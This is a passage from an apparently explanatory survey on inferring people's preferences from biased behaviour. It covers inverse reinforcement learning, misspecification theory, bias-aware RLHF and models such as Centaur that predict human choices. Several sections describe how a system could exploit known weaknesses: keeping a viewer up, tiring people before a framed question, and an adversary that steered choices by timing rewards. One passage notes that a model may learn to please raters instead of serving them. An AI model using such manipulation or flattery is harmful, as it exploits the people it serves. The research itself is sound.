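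### Learning the whole planner

All these models start from a list of possible errors, and people may err in ways that nobody has listed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead. Its planner is a neural network that takes a map of the surroundings and a reward function, and returns a policy. If someone's rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its policies match that person's. The same procedure can then hold the trained network fixed and adjust the rewards until the policies match.

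Without further assumptions this would fail, for the reasons Mindermann and Armstrong gave. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar surroundings. That still leaves the mirror image, in which she is trying to get as little as possible of the opposite reward, so they add one of two alternative assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns from 7,000 policies whose rewards the researchers know, and then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
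- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a perfect simulated planner. The network and the rewards then adjust together to fit 8,000 policies.

They tested both on simulated walkers in a grid with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One walker was perfect and five were biased. Of the biased walkers, two discounted the future as Alice and Beth do, one saw only nearby rewards, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve walkers. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a share of the greatest possible reward. We calculated each group's average from the published results.

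| Planner used to infer the rewards | Six walkers without noise | Six noisy walkers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a perfect walker | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a perfect walker | 96% | 48% | 72% |

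Averaged over all twelve walkers, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but little of the gain came from learning about biases. For walkers whose errors were purely systematic, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed perfection. They did better overall mainly because they could handle both noisy and noiseless walkers, while each fixed assumption suited only one group. Learning about biases helped most clearly with the noisy versions of Alice and Beth. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored about 99% for each of them, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

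Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit is small compared with what a neural network loses through imprecise planning. The table supports this for walkers without noise, where the exact calculation scored 9 percentage points higher than any network. It doesn't settle the question for noisy walkers, because the exact calculation assumed a perfect walker, and Shah and colleagues don't report one that allowed for noise. Like them, we expect better networks to reduce the loss.

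A method can predict a policy well while inferring the preferences behind it badly. Shah and colleagues tested a version that had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, with a score of 3%. Yet when they moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the walkers' moves, this version was the most accurate. For the perfect walker, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-optimal start.

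So the method needs one of two normative assumptions, either that we already know what people want in some situations or that people mostly do what is good for them. If either holds, the system learns R and a model of the whole planner, including errors that nobody has named. Nobody could tell from inspecting such a network that Ana gives in to automatic starts. But an app that had one could run it on thousands of imaginary evenings and find the one that would keep her up longest.

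### Mistakes or hidden reasons?

Economists have worked on the same inference since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They observe people choosing repeatedly from a limited set of options and estimate the preferences behind the choices, usually to predict the effects of a new policy. In one example from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gillingham and colleagues used the behaviour of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars to estimate their preferences. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

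The two fields arrived at the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. Each option is worth R plus an amount that she knows and the observer doesn't, which might depend on her mood that day, and she always chooses the option with the highest total. If the hidden amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution with spread σ, her choices look to the observer exactly like those of a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1/σ.

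At β = 1, a person choosing between rewards of 1 and 2 takes the smaller one about 27% of the time. If these choices are errors, an assistant should try to prevent them. If she has reasons that the assistant can't see, it should leave her alone. Data on her choices can't show which explanation is right, because both give the same probabilities. Anyone who uses the formula to help people has to choose one, and that choice is also a normative assumption.

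People's actions also depend on their beliefs, which makes their rewards even harder to infer. In Ana's simplified evening, with two situations and two actions, an observer who knew how her actions changed the world had to find four unknown rewards from two known values. If the observer also doesn't know where she believes each action leads in each situation, there are four more unknowns, and her discount rate brings the total to nine.

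The standard solution in economics is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. According to the survey, newer methods that avoid modelling these probabilities still rely on this assumption. Assuming rational expectations rules out false beliefs, one of the two systematic errors that Evans and colleagues set out to capture.

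The alternative is to fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. The survey describes how Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players, reasonably assuming that the players want to win. They set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then estimate how players think the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers attribute the players' poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. As in the study of attention, they could infer part of p because they already had R.

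Fixing a few rewards can also be enough to infer the others, if we know people's beliefs and how they discount the future. A common choice is an "anchor" action whose reward is known in every situation. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They set the reward for leaving at 0 and inferred how much readers valued each episode. They used these estimates to compare pricing schemes, and found that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving weaker ones away.

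This model assumes that readers rationally weigh the cost of an episode against what they expect from the rest of the story. If some readers, like Ana, can't stop once they have started, the model counts their weakness as enjoyment. The publisher would then have only an estimate of R that doesn't include biases, but could still use it to charge people when they find it hardest to stop.

The survey finds relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people. One exception is Hoiles and colleagues' (2020) study of YouTube comments, which estimates both what people want and how much effort it takes them to pay attention. It is also unclear how to tell whether someone settled for less because she couldn't work out anything better or because she believed something false. An assistant would need to know which, since she needs help with planning in the first case and correct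 information in the second.

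## What happens when the model of human error is wrong?

A system that treats every mistake as noise will infer from a year of Ana's evenings that she likes late episodes. A system that accounted for her weakness for automatic starts would disregard the evenings when an episode started by itself and infer her preferences from the evenings when none did. The first system misjudges what she wants because its model of human error is wrong. Researchers have measured this kind of misjudgement in simulations, analysed it mathematically and, in 2026, tried to reduce it in the training of language models.

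### Informative mistakes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that, contrary to their expectation, many irrational people are easier to learn from than perfectly rational people, provided the observer knows exactly how they err.

A perfect planner values each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, then takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrational people by changing one part of this calculation at a time. An optimist, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person ignores rewards more than a few steps away.

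These simulated people moved around 20 random environments. Each environment had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three states each carried a reward with one of four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the kind and strength of the irrationality watched up to 30 moves and calculated the probability of each reward function.

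Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from 30 moves than from a rational person's moves. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses, and optimism helped most. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of irrationality because it uses the most informative strength of each kind. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

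A person's mistakes can help an observer learn how strongly she prefers one option to another. Suppose Ana values sleep more than an episode by 1, 2 or 3 units, and an observer wants to know which. If Ana were perfectly rational, she would switch off every night in all three cases, so the observer couldn't learn the size of the difference from her choices. If she were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she would switch off on 73%, 88% or 95% of evenings, and the observer could identify the difference by watching enough evenings. Chan and colleagues proved that this works for any number of possible values. However, the observer has to know β, because Ana's choices depend only on the product of β and the difference.

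The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. She plans a few steps ahead, makes the first move and plans again. The observer knows how far ahead she plans but not how much she cares about her speed. There are four possible levels, which gives the observer 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | What the observer learns | What she does |
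|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 bit | Overtakes off the road if she cares enough about speed, otherwise merges |
| 5 | 0.8 bits | The same |
| 7 | Almost nothing | Always merges between the two cars |

We converted the published figures into bits. The results are what we would expect if two of the four amounts made the driver overtake when she looked three steps ahead, but only one did when she looked five steps ahead.

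A standard IRL algorithm also recovered the short-sighted driver's rewards much more accurately, although Chan and colleagues had to start it from the true answer to keep it from getting stuck. Its estimate for the driver who looked seven steps ahead was poor, but a poor estimate of what someone wants can be good enough in a familiar scene. Driving by this one still scored 0.86, on a scale where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight ahead at a constant speed.

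Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would make sense only where a demonstration can do no harm, because the short-sighted driver in their simulation is informative but drives off the road.

### The cost of assuming noise

The results so far all assume that the observer has the right model of human error. Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the usual Boltzmann model, whatever the person's real irrationality. Its inferences became so bad that it could do better by not watching the person at all.

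When an observer's model of human error is wrong, evidence can leave it worse off than ignorance. Before the first move, the observer gives each of the 64 reward functions, including the true one, a probability of 1 in 64. With a wrong model, each move can count as evidence against the true reward function, and after 30 moves its probability may be one in a million. An assistant that was sure of the wrong answer would see no reason to ask Ana what she wants, though it might have asked if it knew nothing about her.

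In one example, a walker crosses a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it, with one reward near the top and another near the bottom. She looks at most four steps ahead, which is too few to take the top reward into account, so she heads for the bottom one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. If the top is in fact worth 4 and the bottom 1, this observer gives the true values almost no probability. An observer who knew about her four-step limit would conclude only that the bottom reward is worth something to her, and would remain uncertain about the top one.

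Using the wrong model did much more damage than a change in the kind of irrationality did when the observer modelled each kind correctly. But the model doesn't have to be exact. An observer that knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Even an observer that was wrong about the form of a person's short-sightedness did better, such as one that assumed she discounted the future steeply when she actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

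These results look more favourable to modelling biases than those of Shah and colleagues, whose neural networks gained little from learning about biases. Chan and colleagues calculated everything exactly and gave the observer the correct model, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what knowledge of human error is worth.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. Researchers cannot assign an irrationality to a volunteer, and they have no independent record of what a volunteer wants. They could ask, but they would have to assume something about how accurately people report their wishes, and they could not tell from the experiment if that assumption was wrong.

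### How wrong can the model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors a method can tolerate. Let f be the planner that the system assumes and g the person's real planner. If her true reward function is R*, the system observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function Rₕ that would produce the same policy under f, meaning f(Rₕ) = g(R*). The method tolerates the error if Rₕ is always close enough to R*.

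In the 2023 paper, two reward functions are close enough if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this with a distance between 0 and 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions chosen at random are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, optimising one reward function instead of the other can cause only a little regret. The planner f then tolerates g to within a distance ε if four conditions hold:

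1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart, so the method works when its model is right.
3. The assumed planner can produce every policy that the real one can, so the system never observes behaviour that it considers impossible.
4. The two planners differ for at least some reward functions.

The 2023 paper gives results for the three models most common in IRL. In the maximum-entropy model, which is related to the Boltzmann model, people want reward but also, to some degree, want their behaviour to be random.

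| What the system assumes | Errors it tolerates if it only has to find the best policy | Errors it tolerates if it has to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

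The theorem in the second row makes the difference between noise and bias precise. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about the pattern of someone's mistakes and still find the best policy for her, as long as the best action is also her most frequent one. When an episode starts by itself, Ana's most frequent action is to watch, so the theorem does not cover her. It also does not cover employees who usually accept a poor default in their savings plan.

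### Small errors, large mistakes

A system also has to know how much people discount the future and what their actions lead to. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that an error about these, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about as far as a random guess. In 2023 they had presumed that a system that was nearly right about these would infer nearly the right preferences.

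This example uses their method with our numbers. A commuter can go straight to work, which is worth 10 to her, or stop at a café first. A system assumes that she multiplies the value of anything one step later by 0.9. It compares two accounts of what each part of the café route is worth to her.

| | Walk to the café | Walk from the café to work | Value of the café route at 0.9 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
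| First account | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 8.75 |
| Second account | −86 | 105 | 8.5 | 13.75 |

At 0.9 both accounts make the café route worth 8.5, so they predict the same behaviour and the system can't choose between them. But if her real rate is 0.95, she should still go straight to work by the first account and stop at the café by the second.

An error of only 0.001 in the rate would also be enough, but the second account would then need rewards of about −1,350 for the walk to the café and 1,500 for the walk from it, and nobody feels that strongly about either. Ruling out such extreme rewards would therefore protect the system from tiny errors, and Skalse and Abate mention restricting the possible reward functions as a remedy. Such a restriction would help less with larger errors, which are likely because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

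Correcting only part of such a system can also make it worse. In the example, the system sends the commuter straight to work under either account as long as it plans with the rate of 0.9 that it used for learning. It can go wrong if someone corrects the rate to 0.95 but keeps the old reward function.

Errors about where actions lead do similar damage. Skalse and Abate describe a walker who slips, so that a step to the right takes her straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. She would behave the same way on slippery ground under either function. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, a system with the second reward function would keep her from going right.

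Even a system with the right planner has to estimate a person's policy from a limited number of observations. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time. If the system estimates 49.75%, it gets her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. The mistake does little harm if she is nearly indifferent, but she may instead care a great deal and choose very carelessly, in which case it could do serious harm.

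Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the same problem under stronger assumptions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. According to Skalse and Abate, many of their results require a condition called strong log-concavity, and they leave open whether it usually holds. Roughly, the condition means that the fit to the data has a single sharp peak as the reward function varies. A small error in the model or the data can then move the peak only a little, whereas it could move a flat peak a long way.

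Estimates of how strongly someone prefers an option are most sensitive to small changes in behaviour when the person almost never errs. At β = 1, someone who chooses an option 99.3% of the time is estimated to value it about 5 more than the alternative, while someone who chooses it 99.9% of the time is estimated to value it about 6.9 more. That difference of 0.6 percentage points changes the estimate by almost 2, whereas near an even split it would change the estimate by only 0.024. This fits the finding that rational people reveal little about how much they care.

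Skalse and Abate have two further objections to this analysis. It assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. It also measures error as the plain distance between two sets of rewards, so 0.01 and −0.01 count as very close even though they lead to opposite choices.

### The packet she didn't see

A system can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shop that sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and a cheap, dull one that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

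Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts with two equally likely theories. In the first, she values the flashy packet 2 more than the cheap one, and in the second, 2 less. At β = 1, the first theory predicts that she buys the flashy packet 88% of the time, and the second predicts 12%. After one such purchase, the robot is 88% sure that she prefers flashy packets. If it had known that she saw only one packet, it would have learned nothing about which she prefers, because both theories would predict the same purchase. If she prefers the cheap packet, each further purchase of the flashy one makes the robot more confident in the wrong theory.

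Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch by having simulated people demonstrate routes across small grids. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered routes that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best one. A person's choice could then be the worst route on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of her actual preferences. The average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other kinds of mismatch. A few extreme cases account for much of that average, and the typical regret was zero in every group.

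The researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That would not have helped in the supermarket, where the robot wrongly assumed that she had seen a packet she overlooked. Their other suggestion, asking the person which options she considered, would have helped.

### Correcting biased ratings

Wrong assumptions about human error also affect language models, because companies train them partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model usually assumes that a rater prefers the first with probability

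1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the same β for every rating. It treats a biased rating as a noisy report of the rater's true preference.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each rating its own β. One of its examples is the famous question of whether Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who prefers that answer is probably showing a bias, so the rating should count for less.

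A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a bias. The rating then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, a rating with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002. In practice, the method keeps the ratings that the judge trusts and ignores most of the others.

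The judge needs to assess the chosen answer and not just the question, because a rater who avoids the trap in the question about Linda provides especially useful information. A system that distrusted every rating of a tricky question would throw that information away. Horter and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small set of questions. The trained model answered correctly 54.6% of the time when β depended on the chosen answer, but only 9.4% of the time when β depended on the question alone, about the same as with no correction.

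The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and the researchers controlled how many ratings favoured each answer. The untuned language model, Mistral-7B, chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased ratings for each sound one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
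| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learns to give the answer that most ratings favour. If three out of four ratings favour the biased answer, it gives that answer almost every time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made little difference, because a fixed β weakens the sound ratings as much as the biased ones. Adjusting β for each rating allows one sound rating to outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than roughly three times theirs. With five biased ratings to one sound one, the judge has to separate the two kinds more sharply, and accuracy is lower.

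The correction also worked on a second language model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The correction didn't noticeably change the first model's score on an unrelated test of truthfulness. On the smaller set of questions, which had only 21, the corrected model did far better than models trained with a fixed β, but its gain over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

We are cautious about applying these results to real raters, because the study didn't use any. Horter and colleagues created the bias by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the comparisons. Real raters would differ from one another and make mistakes outside the 29 categories. The questions also had right answers, so the researchers could count errors. Whether Lena's pleasure in chocolate that someone calls sweet is a bias or a taste has no right answer. A judge that lowered β for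 her ratings would be overruling her, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

The gains also depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but the gain was 1 point or less for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. For some biases, the judge's scores initially pointed the wrong way. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples per bias (580 in total), and they also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. The judge needed no training, but the method still relied on people who already knew which answers were biased.

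### Accurate preferences or hidden weaknesses?

These findings conflict with Gorman and Armstrong's ordering, which ranks knowledge of human irrationalities as the most dangerous, because an AI without that knowledge is bad at inferring preferences from behaviour. An AI kept ignorant of irrationalities still has to assume something about how people err, so it isn't neutral.

Even a good model of people's errors carries a risk. An AI that knows people's irrationalities (p) and preferences (R) can derive their policy (π), so the more accurately it learns what people want in this way, the better it can predict and exploit them.

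A rough model of error might be a compromise, since Chan and colleagues found that the kind of irrationality often matters more than its exact strength. An AI could know that people are short-sighted without knowing how short-sighted each person is. This would limit some forms of exploitation. For example, a company would need to know how steeply Alice discounts the future to place a doughnut stall exactly where she gives in. But other weaknesses are easy to exploit without any numbers. The designers of a video app need to know only that people tend to keep watching once an episode has started.

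Gorman and Armstrong would rather have the AI learn preferences directly, labelled as preferences. If Ana says at noon that she wants to be asleep by eleven, and the system takes her at her word, that one sentence corrects what the system wrongly inferred from 300 evenings of her viewing. The system doesn't need a model of her weaknesses to use what she said.

However, collecting enough labels takes a lot of work. Shah and colleagues gave their network 7,000 examples with known rewards, even though its world was only a small grid. Horter and colleagues needed 580 labels just to correct a judge that already recognised most of the biases. People's preferences cover far more situations than either experiment did. For unlabelled situations, the system must either generalise from the labels it has or go back to inferring preferences from behaviour, which again requires a model of human error.

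Labels can also be wrong, because labelling is itself human behaviour. Most people would mislabel the answers to the Linda problem, and someone who has just heard a high price may overstate what a box of chocolates is worth to her. More labels from the same people would repeat the same errors, and a model trained on them may learn to produce answers that please its raters instead of answers that serve them. Someone therefore has to understand how people err, even if the AI has no model of it.

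The people who collect the labels could use that knowledge themselves. They could ask Ana about her bedtime at noon rather than when an episode has just started, and ask shoppers about chocolate before they have heard a price. The AI would then receive better labels without being told why its makers asked at those times. But this protects it only from errors its makers know about, and someone has to choose the right moment to ask about each preference they want it to learn.

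## Does predicting people give an AI power over them?

Gorman and Armstrong treat knowledge of a person's policy, π, as a source of power, because an AI that can predict her reactions can use those predictions to choose its actions.

Let π(y | a) be the probability that a person does y after the AI does a, and let a₀ be what the AI would do if it had no interest in y. The most it can gain from knowing π is then

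max over a of π(y | a) − π(y | a₀)

Suppose Ana keeps watching on 90% of evenings when the next episode starts automatically and on 20% when the screen stays still. An app can then raise the chance that she keeps watching by 70 percentage points by starting the next episode for her. Another app with records only of automatic starts could predict her correctly nine times out of ten on such evenings, but it couldn't tell whether the automatic start made any difference. An AI can therefore predict someone very accurately in familiar situations without knowing how to influence them.

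### Predicting the next choice

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The researchers rewrote each experiment as text. In one, the participant reads how leafy and branchy a tree is, decides whether to plant it and learns how many points it earned.

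The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. Before each choice a participant makes, Centaur receives the experiment's instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns each option a probability. Its score is the average of −ln(probability of the option the participant chose), so lower is better. The last column converts each score back into a typical probability.

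| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, and some of the experiments had more than two. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in every experiment except one, but its predictions of single choices are still far from certain. Some of the remaining error is probably noise that no model could predict.

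Centaur could also predict people's choices in experiments that were not in its training data. When a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the specialised model. In a three-option task that had appeared in its training data only in other versions, Centaur's figure was 66% and the specialised model's was 38%. Centaur did much worse on logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of the training data, with 19% compared with Llama's 15%.

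Centaur has learned part of people's policy, but it has no separate account of what they want or where they go wrong. Some psychologists consider this a serious fault. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that reproducing people's behaviour is a sign of thinking as they do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. These objections matter less for an AI whose only aim is to influence someone, because a correct prediction is useful however it was produced.

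### Predicting what people do when things change

A more relevant objection is that Centaur's predictions may fail in new situations. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed its input in three ways:

- **No instructions.** Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks.
- **False instructions.** The researchers replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur ignored the order and again outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks.
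- **Only the choices.** The researchers removed everything except the sequence of letters that the person had pressed. Centaur still did better on two of the four.

The original text gave better results than any of these. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

The test with false instructions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still contained the person's earlier choices. Those showed that she didn't press "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction to do so. The test with bare letters is more convincing, because it shows that some of Centaur's success comes from habits that have little to do with the task. An AI that had learned only such habits wouldn't know what people would do if it changed the task.

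Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur differently, by letting it play whole experiments by itself, building on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. People notice the swap after several rounds and switch to the second option.

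Suppose someone changes sides once in 100 rounds. The rule "she will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. It misses only her change of sides, which is the choice that someone trying to influence her would most want to predict. If the rule plays the game by itself, it never changes sides. Centaur predicted the next choice in this task more accurately than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted.

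The prediction half of that test used data from a simple simulated learner, so it doesn't show how well Centaur predicts people. A second task used human data, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's own play didn't reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played the same task much like people, averaging 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and exploring a similar amount. The two research teams measured different things, and players can earn similar totals in different ways.

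An assistant in conversation with someone sees each of her replies before it has to act again, so it can manage with predictions one step ahead. To plan a long campaign, it would need to predict many steps ahead, which is harder.

### Predicting a population and predicting a person

If 70 out of 100 people accept a default, an AI that knows only this can predict the total very well but will be wrong about 30 of them. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested predictions of both group totals and individual choices in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*.

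First, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot that either asked easy questions or made them compare several items and memorise details. Each person then chose between two options in one of six problems. In one problem, the options were jobs at two colleges, and some participants read that they already worked at one of them. This tests for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Other problems tested framing, the influence of how the options are described.

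The demanding conversation made two of the three framing effects stronger, while status quo bias didn't change noticeably. In a problem about risky plans, the effect rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 means the wording makes no difference and 3.14 means it decides every choice. A manipulative assistant that knew this could tire someone out before asking her a carefully worded question.

The researchers then asked language models to predict each participant's choice. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its answers to the question alone were sometimes wrong more often than right, so the third column shows how accurate they would have been if they were all reversed. This assumes that the model always picked one of the two options.

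| Choice | Question alone | Question alone, reversed | With personal details and the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe plan | 52% | 48% | 60% |
| Restaurant, by distance | 47% | 53% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Road safety budget | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 72% | 76% |
| College job | 61% | 39% | 53% |

Without any information about individuals, GPT-4.1 predicted the investment choice correctly 28% of the time. The question has two answers, so it was consistently choosing the less popular one, and reversing its predictions gives 72%. Using personal details and the conversation gives 76%, only four points more. If we take the better of the second and third columns for each problem, the average is 63%, compared with 62% for the predictions that used everything. This comparison slightly favours the simple method, because we pick the better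 direction after seeing the results, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing useful about individuals.

A further test by Pilli and Nallur supports the same conclusion. They replaced everything participants had said to the chatbot with random text, and accuracy hardly changed.

GPT-4.1 was better at predicting populations. It correctly predicted whether people as a group would show a bias in 9 of 12 cases, which covered six problems, each after an easy and a demanding conversation. However, it often exaggerated the size of the bias. After the easy conversation, the effect of already having one of the college jobs was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for the model. This may be partly because the researchers had the model always give its most likely answer. If 65% of people would stay in their job, a model with that setting would predict that everyone stays. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice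 Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers' paper on the status quo problems, says that models "reproduced human biases with precision", which is hard to reconcile with a sixfold exaggeration.

Newer models weren't always better. With the same neutral instructions, GPT-5 was right in only 4 of the 12 cases.

### Models that expect people to be rational

A language model not specially trained on human choices may also overestimate how rational people are. Offered either $6 for certain or a 70% chance of $10, many people take the $6, even though the gamble pays $7 on average. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on predicting people's choices in 9,831 problems of this type.

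When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option worth more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers closer to people's choices than its predictions about people had been. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but not much better at predicting people, and GPT-4-Turbo seems to have ignored the probabilities in some problems.

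People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer someone's preferences from her choices, and GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. Both the model and the judges reasoned as if the person had chosen rationally. If researchers use human judgement to check whether an AI has understood someone's preferences, as Evans and colleagues did with their walks to lunch, the AI may pass because the judges share its error.

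If Ana told such a model that she valued sleep, it would predict that she switches off. It would be equally bad at exploiting her weakness for automatic starts and at helping her with it. These were models from 2024, and anyone with records of human choices can easily correct the error. Binz and colleagues turned Llama into Centaur by adding only 0.15% to its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and training it for five days on one processor. A company that trains a model to predict its customers can't rely on the model to keep predicting that they will act rationally.

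### From prediction to steering

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of people's choices to steer them. In their simplest experiment, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before every choice, an AI adversary secretly decided which squares would earn a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often.

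The method had three steps:

1. A neural network learned to predict people's next choice from the records of 484 people who had played without an adversary.
2. The adversary practised against this network. It earned a point whenever the network chose the target.
3. The adversary played against 157 new people, while the network followed each person's choices to keep its predictions up to date.

The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

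The adversary succeeded by timing the rewards. It tended to put a reward on the target when the person was likely to choose the target, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. As a simplified example, if she always had an 80% chance of choosing the target, she would receive about 20 of the target's 25 rewards but only about 5 of the other square's 25, so from her point of view the target would be the better choice.

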